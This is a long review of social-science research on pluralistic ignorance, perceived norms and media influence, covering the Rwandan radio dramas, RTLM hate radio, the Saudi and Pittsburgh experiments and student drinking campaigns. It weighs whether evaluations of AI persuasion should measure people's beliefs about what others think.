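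In Kuran's model, people gain more from publicly siding with the government or the opposition the more support that side has, but they suffer psychologically when they misrepresent themselves. Nobody knows the totals in advance, so people choose based on the share they expect the opposition to have. In one of Kuran's numerical cases, the opposition loses all its support if people expect its share to be below 20%, but grows until everyone has joined if they expect a share above 20%. Private preferences are the same in both outcomes, so news that many people have been hiding their views could be enough to start a revolution.

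In the reverse case, a fifth of the population privately holds the opposition's position in full, but nobody supports it openly because everyone expects everyone else to stay loyal. An attitude survey would detect this discontent but give a misleading picture of what people were about to do.

In Kuran's model, no increase in the opposition's expected support will start a revolution if too few people privately want change. A false report of what others think can prompt or suppress behaviour that people are already inclined towards, but the model gives no reason to think such a report can create the inclination.

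Kuran later applied the theory to the events of 1989 in eastern Europe. In *Now out of Never*, he argued that people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of a successful uprising. The theory explains well why such events are surprising, but it is hard to test because hidden preferences become visible mainly after a regime has fallen.

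### How misperceptions form and end

Granovetter and Kuran took people's private preferences as given. Gavrilets and colleagues built a model in which actions, attitudes and second-order beliefs all affect one another. A person's action, x, is 1 for publicly supporting a new norm, −1 for publicly supporting the old one and 0 for keeping quiet. Her attitude is y, and her belief about the average attitude of others is ỹ. She chooses the action with the highest utility:

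u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

Here b is the material benefit of the new norm and c is what she loses by taking a public stand. The weight k₁ is how much she cares about acting on her own attitude, and k₂ is how much she cares about fitting in with what she thinks others believe. Keeping quiet always has a utility of 0.

In the example town, x = 1 could stand for objecting to harassment and x = −1 for defending it. Suppose a resident has an attitude of 0.6 against harassment, and b = 0, c = 0.3, k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 1 (all invented). Objecting is then worth −0.3 + 0.3 + ỹ = ỹ, so she objects if she thinks the town leans against harassment. If she thinks of every neighbour as firmly for or against it, her threshold is one half. When she estimates that 65% are against harassment, ỹ is 0.3 and she objects, but when she estimates 40%, ỹ is −0.2 and she keeps quiet. If k₂ were 4, the 40% estimate would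 make defending harassment worth +0.2 to her, and she would defend it despite privately opposing it.

After each action, people's attitudes move towards what they have just done and what they see others doing. Our resident stayed silent, so her attitude moves from 0.6 towards 0. If this is right, a change in perceived norms could eventually change private attitudes too, but a survey taken straight after the broadcast would be too early to detect that later change.

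In the model, misperceptions can arise even when everyone speaks honestly. Suppose a new norm brings some benefit and people begin to favour it. Others can't see this change in someone who hasn't yet changed their behaviour. The first few people who do change their behaviour barely affect the average, and they are slow to assume that others have changed their minds too. Beliefs about others therefore lag behind attitudes. The gap grows, then shrinks as more people switch. It peaks earlier and higher in loose cultures, and lasts longer in tight ones.

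The misperception eventually disappears when everyone can observe the whole population, and it was gone by the end of the long, 25,000-step simulations. Local misperceptions can persist when people observe only those they are connected to. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that 500 steps might take 50 to 100 days for a daily habit such as recycling, but 10 to 40 years for an issue like abortion that people encounter weekly or monthly. To correct misperceptions sooner, they recommend publicising accurate opinion polls in loose cultures and making it safer to speak in tight ones, for example through anonymity or legal protection.

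*The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) presents a rival model that gives less reason to expect misperceptions to fade. In this model, people can overcome their ignorance by the end of one meeting, but it can return at the next. The ignorance persists when people rarely imitate each other and a minority has strong influence at the start.

Neither result shows what AI could do. Gavrilets and colleagues deliberately left out news outlets and algorithms that amplify some opinions over others, and a broadcast or a chatbot would have its effect through that kind of amplification. Their work makes it plausible that people can form and keep a false picture of public opinion, but evaluators would still have to measure how much an AI system can contribute to it.

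### Why second-order questions may not be enough

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe considers coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. He argues that people then need common knowledge, not just accurate beliefs about what others think.

Suppose that after the broadcast each household gets a private letter correctly stating that 70% of the town is opposed, and that a resident now objects publicly only if he expects at least half the town to join him. If he thinks his neighbours still put opposition at 40%, he will expect them to stay silent and will stay silent too. The average estimate of opposition has risen from 40% to 70%, but still nobody objects. If the figure were announced at a town meeting instead, the average estimate would also be 70%, but all 70 opponents might object. An evaluator who asked only the second-order question would get the same answer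 in both cases. The political scientist Eric Arias later tested this kind of difference in Mexico with a radio drama.

Chwe gives an example from the 1996 Republican presidential primary. A firm working for Bob Dole made more than 10,000 phone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. When criticized, Dole's campaign said the calls mirrored its television advertisements. But people who see a television advertisement know that many others are watching it too, whereas people who received a call had little idea who else had been called.

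A private conversation with a chatbot is more like the phone call. If Chwe is right, such conversations should be a poor way to get people to act together, even if they persuade each person that most others agree. They may work better for stopping people from acting together, since a resident who doubts that others will support him has enough reason to stay silent. Chwe doesn't discuss chatbots, and this prediction needs testing.

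People may be unable to think through an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, but Chwe argues that they don't have to, because they recognise situations that create common knowledge, such as making eye contact. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found some support for this. Participants read stories in which two characters either saw an event together or learned of it in more private ways. When the characters had seen it together, 63.3% of participants thought that endlessly nested beliefs about each other's knowledge were justified, compared with 23.3% when one character had learned of it without the other's knowledge.

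What people think others know also affects what they do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes an experiment in which participants played a baker who had to decide whether to make hot dog buns without being sure that the butcher would make hot dogs. About 10% took the risk when they had heard the day's price but knew nothing about what the butcher knew. Just under half did when they also knew something about what the butcher knew. The original paper, *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, found that a public announcement led even more people to take the risk.

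De Freitas and colleagues point out that no finite set of nested beliefs logically amounts to common knowledge, so evaluators couldn't establish it even by adding a question about third-order beliefs. It may be more useful to ask participants how many other people they think received the same message.

### Objections to the models

All these models assume that people become more willing to act when they expect more others to join, but evidence from Hong Kong's democracy movement suggests otherwise. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, in *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, asked university students whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest and how many others they thought would go. The day before the protest, they gave a random subset true information about other students' plans. Students who raised their estimates of turnout became less likely to attend, and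 those who lowered them became more likely. Shadmehr (2019), in *Protest Puzzles*, notes that almost all current models of protest predict the opposite of this result.

This is a serious problem for inferring behaviour from perceived norms. It isn't clearly a reason to stop measuring them, because the students did respond to their beliefs about others, just in an unexpected direction. They may have reasoned that a large march could manage without them. A bystander to harassment could likewise decide he needn't object if he expects plenty of others to. The experiment also changed beliefs about what others would *do*, and a student can expect low turnout while knowing that most of his friends would approve of his going. The direction of the effect probably depends on whether an extra participant mainly gains safety from the others or mainly duplicates their efforts, and evaluators would have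 to check which applies.

A second Hong Kong experiment supports part of the case by showing that behaviour can change without a measurable change in attitudes. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used incentives to get randomly chosen students to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences hadn't changed. New friendships or habit could explain this, so the result doesn't show that perceived norms were responsible.

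The other main objection is that thresholds are hard to observe. Granovetter acknowledged that they are difficult to measure with confidence before people act, and that a person's threshold changes with the situation. One way to estimate thresholds is from the order in which people act. David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to relate women's thresholds to their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of standard methods. Above that level they were far better, although Granovetter cautions that some of the characteristics couldn't have been measured in advance.

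Simulating a town with AI agents would avoid waiting for people to act, but this doesn't yet look reliable. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had groups of 20 agents discuss a norm that 16 of them had instructions to oppose privately. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the private opponents failed to oppose the norm in public. When one participant then openly dissented, a wave of opposition followed in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models. YS concludes that such simulations may make social norms look more stable than they are among people.

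Without knowing people's thresholds, evaluators can't predict how many bystanders a 10-point change in perceived norms would silence. But they also can't reliably predict how many actions would follow from a 10-point change in attitudes, as the petition experiments showed. Hidden thresholds are therefore a reason to measure behaviour alongside perceived norms wherever possible, as researchers did in Saudi Arabia after correcting men's beliefs about support for women working outside the home.

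### Four questions of fact

Whether persuasion evaluations should include perceived norms depends on the answers to four questions:

- Do media change perceived norms separately from people's own attitudes? If the two always move together, attitude scores already contain most of the information.
- Do perceived norms change behaviour, and in which direction? If people ignore their beliefs about others when they act, a change in those beliefs matters much less.
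- Can AI systems change perceived norms? People may not believe what a chatbot tells them about their neighbours, and a private conversation lacks the publicity of a broadcast.
- Can researchers measure perceived norms well? If the answers are mostly guesses or projections of people's own views, adding the questions could produce noise that looks like evidence of harm.

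## Whether media change perceived norms without changing private beliefs

The best-known test of whether a broadcast can change perceived norms without changing private beliefs took place in Rwanda, where ten years earlier a radio station had urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority.

### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

In 2004, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") was a new Rwandan radio soap opera about two fictional villages. Land is scarce, the government favours one village, and relations worsen until the richer village is attacked. Some characters oppose the leaders who want violence. Among them are a boy and a girl from opposite villages who fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. The story paralleled the history of Hutus and Tutsis, though censorship kept the writers from naming either group.

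To influence listeners, the writers had wise characters explain how violence builds up and how people recover from trauma. They also showed recognisable, ordinary Rwandans making friends across group lines and arguing with their leaders, which might change listeners' ideas of how people like them behave.

Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the drama *Musekeweya* in 12 communities. Eight came from the general population, two consisted of genocide survivors, and two consisted of Twa, a minority who make up about 1% of Rwandans. She paired each community with one of the same kind that was similar in characteristics such as housing quality and education. In each of the six pairs, she randomly chose one community to hear the drama and the other to hear a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. She also randomly selected 40 adults from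 each community's official list of residents, for a total of 480 participants.

For a year, Rwandan research assistants visited both groups every month and played that month's four 20-minute episodes. Participants in each group listened together, as Rwandans often do, so the two groups differed only in what they heard. *Musekeweya* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health group not to listen to it and promised them recordings of the whole year's episodes at the end. If some of them listened anyway, she would have underestimated the drama's effect.

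Interviewers then read statements aloud, and participants responded to each by pointing to one of four circles, from the smallest (strongly disagree, scored 1) to the largest (strongly agree, scored 4). Paluck classed each statement as a personal belief or a social norm. The table shows shortened versions of the main statements.

| Statement | Paluck's category | Reconciliation listeners compared with health listeners |
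|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | Same (average 3.62) |
| Bystanders to evil acts share responsibility | Belief | No clear difference (3.11 against 3.21) |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | No clear difference (3.59 against 3.65) |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | Agreed less (3.29 against 3.49) |
| I advise my children to marry within our group | Norm | Agreed less |
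| It is naive to trust | Norm | Agreed less (1.81 against 2.01) |
| If we disagree with someone, we should keep quiet | Norm | Agreed less |
| I should never talk about my painful experiences | Norm | Agreed less |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | No clear difference (3.0 against 3.1) |

None of the seven beliefs about violence and trauma moved clearly in the direction the drama encouraged, but four of the five norms did. After a year of *Musekeweya*, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within the group had about a 40% chance. Paluck suggests that the lessons about violence failed because listeners compared them with their own extensive experience. The drama taught that violence builds up gradually, but one participant recalled that the killing "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

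A demand effect probably doesn't explain this pattern. The drama's characters stated its lessons about violence and trauma outright, so participants could have repeated them to please the researchers, but they didn't.

Paluck also observed what people did when they thought the study was over. At a farewell party, each community received a stereo and a set of cassettes and had to decide how to share them and who would supply the batteries, while two researchers took notes at the back. In the health communities, someone would typically propose handing everything to the local authority, and the others would agree. In the reconciliation communities, people often objected, saying for instance that the group itself should look after the stereo. Paluck counted one dissenting opinion across the six health communities and seven across the six reconciliation communities. The counts were the same for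 comments about the group's ability to cooperate.

### Six pairs of communities

Paluck randomised whole communities, so the comparison of behaviour depends on only six pairs. The reconciliation community raised more dissent in four pairs and tied in the other two. If the drama had no effect, the reconciliation community would still lead in all four untied pairs one time in 16. Combining the two kinds of comment gives a stronger result, because the reconciliation community then leads in all six pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

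The interviews supplied 480 sets of answers, but people who have listened together for a year may influence one another. Paluck adjusted for this, which hardly changed her margins of error. However, the standard adjustment tends to understate uncertainty with only 12 communities. This probably matters little for the effects on intermarriage and dissent (p = 0.01), but the effects on trust and on talking about trauma (p = 0.04) are less secure.

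J-PAL's *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda* summarises a related evaluation with 556 participants, which also found that a radio drama had little effect on individual beliefs and attitudes. The evaluation is part of the same research programme, so it isn't an independent replication.

### What the Rwandan questions measured

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem than the sample. Most of Paluck's norm statements asked participants what they themselves did or recommended rather than what they thought other people believed. A woman who rejects the statement that people should keep quiet when they disagree may be describing what her community expects or giving her own opinion. Only the statement about mistrust in the community clearly concerned other people, and answers to it didn't change.

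The belief statements also differed from typical attitude questions. Whether mass violence grows out of small acts is a question about causes, and people with the same values could disagree about it. A persuasion evaluation would more likely ask whether people should speak up when they disagree, and the drama had one of its largest effects on answers to that question. So an evaluator who asked only about participants' own attitudes might well have detected the change that Paluck attributes to norms.

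In a commentary, the psychologists Ervin Staub and Laurie Pearlman, whose work informed the drama's lessons, questioned whether some of these statements measured norms. Paluck replied in *What's in a Norm?* with further experimental and survey evidence, and still argued that the drama had changed shared perceptions of typical or prescribed behaviour but not beliefs.

The focus groups support her conclusion better than the interviews do. In private, participants in both the health and reconciliation groups agreed that there was mistrust in their community. When researchers asked again in front of neighbours, 39% of the comments in the health groups flatly denied it, compared with 7% in the reconciliation groups. People in the health groups were apparently hiding a view that most of their neighbours shared, and listeners to the reconciliation drama did this much less. The two groups' private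 answers were almost the same, so a private survey alone would have missed the difference. But the focus groups show only that the reconciliation listeners were more willing to speak, not what they thought their neighbours believed.

Listening in groups may have been essential to the drama's influence. Both sets of communities did it, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but the drama might not have had the same influence on people listening alone. Paluck points out that people who hear a programme together also learn that the others have heard it and how they react. When one character said that people should tolerate and respect each other's ideas, a man in the audience called out that everyone should repeat those words, and a discussion followed. His reaction gave his neighbours evidence of what at least one real member of their community thought.

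This also makes it hard to say which change came first. Listeners may have become more outspoken because they perceived a new norm, or they may have perceived a new norm because their group had become more outspoken. Paluck thinks both probably happened. Since everyone in her experiment listened in groups, she couldn't test how the drama would have affected people listening alone.

### The same drama in private and in public

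*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias, 2019) compared private with public listening. Arias and the Mexico office of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, produced a 57-minute audio drama for San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in the state of Oaxaca. It follows a young couple whose marriage begins happily, until the husband gradually becomes violent. The script made claims about local opinion, such as "citizens of Quialana believe that beating women is wrong", instead of simply saying that beating women is wrong.

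The town hall had a loudspeaker, but because of the steep terrain only part of the town could hear it clearly. Arias used this to create four groups:

- Some households outside the loudspeaker's range, chosen at random, received the drama on a CD. The fieldworkers presented it as an exclusive preview and hinted that no other household might have one.
- The other households outside the range received nothing and served as the baseline.
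- Some households within range, chosen at random, received an invitation to hear the broadcast together in a cafeteria next to the town hall.
- The other households within range could hear the broadcast from home.

If the drama works by persuading individuals, the CD should have an effect. If it works because people know that others are hearing the same thing, as Chwe's theory of common knowledge implies, only the public versions should have an effect. Arias surveyed 340 people over the next few days. The table shows how each group differed from the baseline, after adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall. The first two rows are in standard deviations and the rest in percentage points. A dagger marks differences significant at the 5% level.

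| Outcome | CD | Loudspeaker | Invitation to meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says violence against women happens in the town | −0.10 | +0.42† | +0.29 |
| Thinks neighbours see it as a serious problem | −0.14 | +0.43† | +0.63† |
| Would teach a child that men share the housework | −6 | +3 | +9 |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | −4 | +10 | +14† |
| Signed a petition for a women's support group | −3 | +1 | +16† |

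The CD had no detectable effect on anything, even though every household that received it played it. Hearing in private that the citizens of Quialana reject violence didn't make people more likely to think their neighbours rejected it. The public versions changed both the views people expressed and what they thought their neighbours believed. Only about one in four invited households sent anyone to the cafeteria, but the invitation still had an effect, perhaps because the others heard the loudspeaker and knew that a meeting was taking place.

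Paluck found a change in norms without a change in personal beliefs, whereas in Arias's public conditions both changed. The loudspeaker affected the two almost equally. The meeting's effect on perceived norms was about twice its effect on personal beliefs, but the margins of error are too wide to show that the effects differed. An evaluator who had asked only the first question in the table would still have detected the loudspeaker's effect.

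But the first question, whether violence against women happens in Quialana, is an odd measure of personal belief because it is closer to a descriptive norm than to an attitude. Arias argues that it shows whether people recognise certain behaviour as violence and are willing to say so. The question about sharing housework is nearer to an ordinary attitude question, and the loudspeaker's effect on it was 3 points, with a margin of about 12 points either way. The loudspeaker may therefore have changed people's estimates of their neighbours' views without changing their own attitudes about gender, but the experiment was too small to tell.

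The design is also weak in its most important comparison, between public and private listening. Arias randomly chose who received a CD and who received an invitation, but the terrain determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so the comparison is also between two parts of town. Housing records showed no notable differences between the two parts, and the results were similar among households within 300 metres of the town hall. These checks make a hidden difference less likely but don't rule it out.

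The finding about the CD is also imprecise, because only 59 people in the survey lived in households that received one. The CD's effect on what they thought their neighbours believed could plausibly be anywhere from −0.55 to +0.27 standard deviations. AI conversations raised support for petitions by 0.15 standard deviations in the UK experiments, and the survey would probably have missed an effect of that size from the CD.

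People who had heard a public broadcast against domestic violence may only have learned what they were supposed to say. Arias acknowledges this and argues that a change in what people are willing to say in public would be a change in norms. That is reasonable if the aim is to study norms, but such a change doesn't show that people had revised their estimates of their neighbours' private views.

### Hate radio during the genocide

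Both dramas had benign aims, but the worry about AI is that it could make people more willing to harm others. The closest evidence for that comes from Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the station that called for the extermination of the Tutsis in 1994. The genocide killed at least 500,000 Tutsis in about three months.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. He couldn't simply compare places with good and poor reception, because the station's founders may have put the transmitters where they expected the most support. Instead, he relied on Rwanda's hills, which can block the signal to one of two neighbouring villages even when both are equally high up and equally far from a transmitter. He used a detailed map of the terrain to predict what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM. He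 then compared villages within the same commune (a local district), adjusting for altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. After these adjustments, the remaining differences in predicted reception depended mostly on where hills happened to block the signal.

He measured participation by how many people local courts later prosecuted for violence in each village. In simplified form, his equation was:

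log(number prosecuted) = β × (share of village with reception) + adjustments

His estimates of β were about 0.5, which, because the outcome is a logarithm, means that a village with full reception had 62% to 69% more prosecutions than a village with none. Few villages were at either extreme, so a more realistic comparison is an increase of one standard deviation in reception, which raised participation by 12% to 13%. Radio Rwanda, the government station, broadcast much less extreme material, and reception of it had no detectable effect. This suggests that the content of RTLM's broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio signal.

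Participation in organised militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had better radio reception, regardless of the villages' own reception. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such effect at greater distances or for attacks by people outside the militias. He attributed the participation of about 51,000 perpetrators, 10% of the total, to RTLM. About 22,000 of them were militia members, and he estimated that about 16,000 of those members took part because of broadcasts to nearby villages.

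Militia violence also rose little at low levels of reception but sharply once most of a village could hear the station, though the margins of error were wide. Granovetter's threshold model would produce a pattern like this, as would any process in which each new participant makes it easier for the next to join.

Prosecution data can't show which beliefs RTLM changed. It called Tutsis cockroaches, which may have made some listeners hate them more. It also made clear that the government would not punish killing or looting, which would have led people to expect more tolerance of these crimes even if their own attitudes stayed the same. It warned that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy, and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, so some people may have joined out of fear. Sometimes it announced where specific people were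 hiding, which would have helped those who already meant to kill them. Each of these broadcasts would have increased prosecutions, and nobody had surveyed listeners' attitudes or their expectations of others.

The spillovers don't settle the matter either. Yanagizawa-Drott's 2012 version of *Propaganda and Conflict* included a model in which mass media make violence more likely by helping people coordinate. The model fits the spread of militia violence, but so does a simpler account in which militia members who heard the radio went to the next village and recruited people there. In the 2014 version, he says separating such explanations is beyond the scope of his study.

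### Doubts about the effect of RTLM

Other researchers question whether the station mattered this much. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM, not who listened to it. The objection is fair, although Danning worked for a free-speech organisation when he wrote the critique. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying radios to the fields and listening in bars and markets. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. If such habits were common in Rwanda, listening varied less between villages than reception did.

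Danning also points out that 34% of households owned a radio, although Yanagizawa-Drott's measure implies that only about 20% of the population could receive RTLM. This is weaker evidence, since people could have bought radios to listen to Radio Rwanda. Random errors in a measure of listening generally make a real effect look smaller than it is, so Danning's objection doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate of 10% is too high. It could be too high if the errors were systematic, for instance if terrain affected both the predicted signal and where people chose to live.

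Danning then tested whether knowing a village's reception helps predict its violence. He fitted the statistical model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict the rest, repeating this with 100 random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model correctly picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without it. Reception is therefore nearly useless for forecasting where violence will be worst. The result is weaker evidence against the claim that RTLM had an effect, because a difference of 12% could easily be hidden by the other differences between villages.

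Danning also reviews research that gives radio a smaller role. Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed the data by commune and found no significant association between reception and killing. But Yanagizawa-Drott's method relies on differences between villages within a commune, which averaging over whole communes removes. Scott Straus's interviews with 210 perpetrators are harder to reconcile with a large effect of radio. Most said that local people had recruited them, and Straus notes that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. He still found some evidence that the station influenced the most committed perpetrators. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, on the political science blog Good Authority, adds that an estimate of the station's local effect can't disprove Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence.

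Evidence from Nazi Germany also suggests that the audience matters. According to Danning's summary of work by Maja Adena and colleagues, antisemitic radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places where antisemitism had historically been strong, but reduced them where it had been weak. If the broadcasts had simply taught everyone that persecution was now acceptable, they should have shifted denunciations in the same direction everywhere. Listeners in the less antisemitic places may have rejected the message, or they may have learned from it how far their own community differed from the government. Distinguishing these explanations would require a measure of what listeners thought their neighbours believed.

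### From radio to AI

This evidence gives evaluators a reason to ask about perceived norms, but it doesn't establish that media can change second-order beliefs without changing people's own attitudes. Paluck found something close to that, but her norm questions were mostly about participants' own views. Arias did ask a second-order question, but the answers changed together with his measure of personal belief. Yanagizawa-Drott measured neither second-order beliefs nor personal attitudes.

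A conversation with a chatbot is private, so it resembles Arias's CD more than his loudspeaker. The CD described what listeners' neighbours thought, but the listeners don't seem to have believed it or acted on it. This is a reason to doubt that an AI system could easily change perceived norms one user at a time. But a chatbot can respond to a sceptical user and offer figures when asked for evidence of what the town believes, which the drama on the CD couldn't do. The CD also lasted only an hour, while Paluck's participants heard their drama for a year. An AI evaluation with one short conversation might miss an effect that builds up slowly.

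Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity in both experiments by asking participants for their own views and their estimates of others' views on the same statement, such as Paluck's about keeping quiet. A change in the estimates alone would be direct evidence that perceived norms can change without a change in private beliefs.

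## Whether perceived norms change behaviour

Measuring perceived norms adds little to a persuasion evaluation unless people consider their neighbours' opinions when deciding what to do. Experiments in Saudi Arabia and the United States suggest that they do, at least when others can see the results of their choices. Campaigns against student drinking and messages about climate change have relied on the same idea, with much weaker results.

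### Married men in Saudi Arabia

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say over whether their wives take a job, and neighbours can easily see whether a woman goes out to work. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4% said their wives worked outside the home. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether men were reluctant to let their wives work partly because they misjudged what other men thought about it.

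The researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey on his phone, each man said whether he agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home". He then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. Overall, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

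To check whether the men were hiding their real opinions from the researchers, the team ran a "list experiment" in the national survey. Some men saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. Others did the same with a list that also included the statement about women working. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who support the statement, and no individual has to reveal his answer. Estimated support was 80% with this method and 82% when the researchers asked directly, so most of the stated support was probably genuine.

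About half of the men in Riyadh, chosen at random, then saw a chart showing how many in their session had agreed. Afterwards, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would email her about jobs outside the home. Of the men who had seen the chart, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who hadn't.

If the chart worked by correcting mistakes, it should have had the most effect on men who had guessed too low. Sign-ups in this group (which also includes a few men who guessed exactly right) rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among men who had guessed too high, sign-ups fell from 30.9% to 28.2%, which could easily be chance. This is the expected pattern, but the difference between the two groups' responses wasn't statistically significant.

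Three to five months later, interviewers telephoned the men and reached 381 whose answers they could match to the original survey.

| Husband's report | Had not seen the chart | Had seen the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife has had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now works outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
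| Average estimate of neighbours who support women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All of these differences except the one in employment were statistically significant. But the numbers of women are small. The interview figures represent 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other, and they rely on husbands' reports. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the later effect came from a lasting change in perceived norms and how much from the job service, which had more subscribers in the group that saw the chart.

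The researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart, a gap that matters for persuasion evaluations. The chart may have changed some men's attitudes as well as their estimates. Attitude change probably isn't the main explanation for the effect, because the effect was the same size among men who had supported women working from the start. Those men might still have become more confident in that view.

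A further experiment gave the same information to women. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between a day of telephone interviewing from home and a day of face-to-face interviewing in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of them, chosen at random, first learned that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to about 26%. The jobs were real, and the attendance figures came from the company's records.

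The misperception seems to replicate, although this depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that male and female students at King Saud University also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was very different when the questions were about the effect on the family.

### Public and private donations in Pittsburgh

In Saudi Arabia, accurate information made people more willing to do something that most of them already approved of. The concern about AI is closer to the opposite case, in which people come to expect others to tolerate something harmful. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) studied this with 1,600 residents of the Pittsburgh area. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully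 tell a random half of the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had.

They then offered each participant an extra dollar for authorising a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants less immigration. Participants read that its founder had called for a clear European-American majority in the country. The donation came from the researchers' money, so anyone who refused gave up a dollar to avoid supporting the group or being seen to support it.

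All participants knew that the results would appear on a website open to other participants from the area. Half, again chosen at random, read that the site would give only overall percentages. The rest read that it would show their individual decisions, and the wording hinted that their names might appear too. The site never showed names. The table gives the share who authorised the donation.

| | Private decision | Public decision |
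|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

People who thought they lived in Clinton territory were less willing to support the group when others might find out. News of Trump's victory removed that reluctance and raised public donations by 13 percentage points. Private donations, the experiment's closest measure of people's own attitudes, changed by an estimated 0.4 points, with a margin of about 6 points either way. An evaluator who counted only private donations would have missed the increase in public ones.

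Participants also estimated what percentage of Pittsburgh voters would agree with the founder's statement. The average was 42.6% among those who heard about Clinton's victory and 50.1% among those who heard about Trump's. The researchers used these answers to estimate how strongly behaviour responds to perceived norms, which is *d* in the formula for effects on action. For public decisions, hearing about Trump's victory instead of Clinton's raised estimates by 5.5 points, and each point raised donations by 2.3 percentage points, for a total increase of about 13 percentage points. For private decisions, the same news raised estimates by 9.5 points, but *d* was approximately zero.

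The researchers in effect obtained 2.3 by dividing one change by the other, which assumes that the news affected donations only through perceived norms. They also asked for the estimates after the donation decision, so some donors may have raised their estimates to justify their donations.

Bursztyn and colleagues inferred how much tolerance participants expected from the gap between public and private donations, rather than asking them how they thought others would react to a donor. In a second experiment, they tested whether observers are more tolerant when a view is popular. They asked 1,830 people who had identified as Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had authorised the donation. On average, the Democrats gave 88 cents to people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, and 78 to 81 cents to other donors. The share who gave nothing was 8% for public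 donors in areas Trump won and 18% to 22% for the others.

The researchers' explanation is that the Democrats were less sure that a public donor in such an area was xenophobic, because he might have been giving in to local pressure. If so, people's opinion of a view can stay the same while they become more lenient towards someone who expresses it. People who expect to be tolerated would then be partly right, which would encourage more people to speak.

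Because the Pittsburgh experiment had no group that heard nothing about the election, it can't show on its own whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier experiment around the 2016 election supports the first explanation, because people were less willing to donate publicly than privately before the vote but not in the week after it. Authorising a donation that costs the participant nothing is also a much milder act than attacking someone. Chicago magazine's *How President Trump Is Eroding Norms* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warning that the early findings don't demonstrate an erosion of norms against hatred, let alone violence.

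### Student drinking

Students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, so many universities have tried telling them the true figures in the hope that they will drink less. Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues (2015), in *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students*, reviewed trials of this approach for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Some trials gave students personal feedback online, by post or face to face, while others ran campus-wide marketing campaigns.

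After four months or more, the effects were small at best. One kind of feedback reduced drinking by 0.32 days a week, from an average of 2.74. In 11 studies with 7,198 participants, students' average peak blood alcohol level fell from 0.144% to 0.135%. Foxcroft and colleagues judged the effects too small to matter for policy or practice and warned that bias in the trials could have produced some of them.

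*New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a post on a website about this approach, interprets the review more favourably. It points out that the review included only three studies of marketing campaigns and that face-to-face feedback appeared to reduce drinking frequency and alcohol-related problems. Having so few campaign studies is a good reason not to dismiss campus-wide campaigns, but it isn't evidence that they work.

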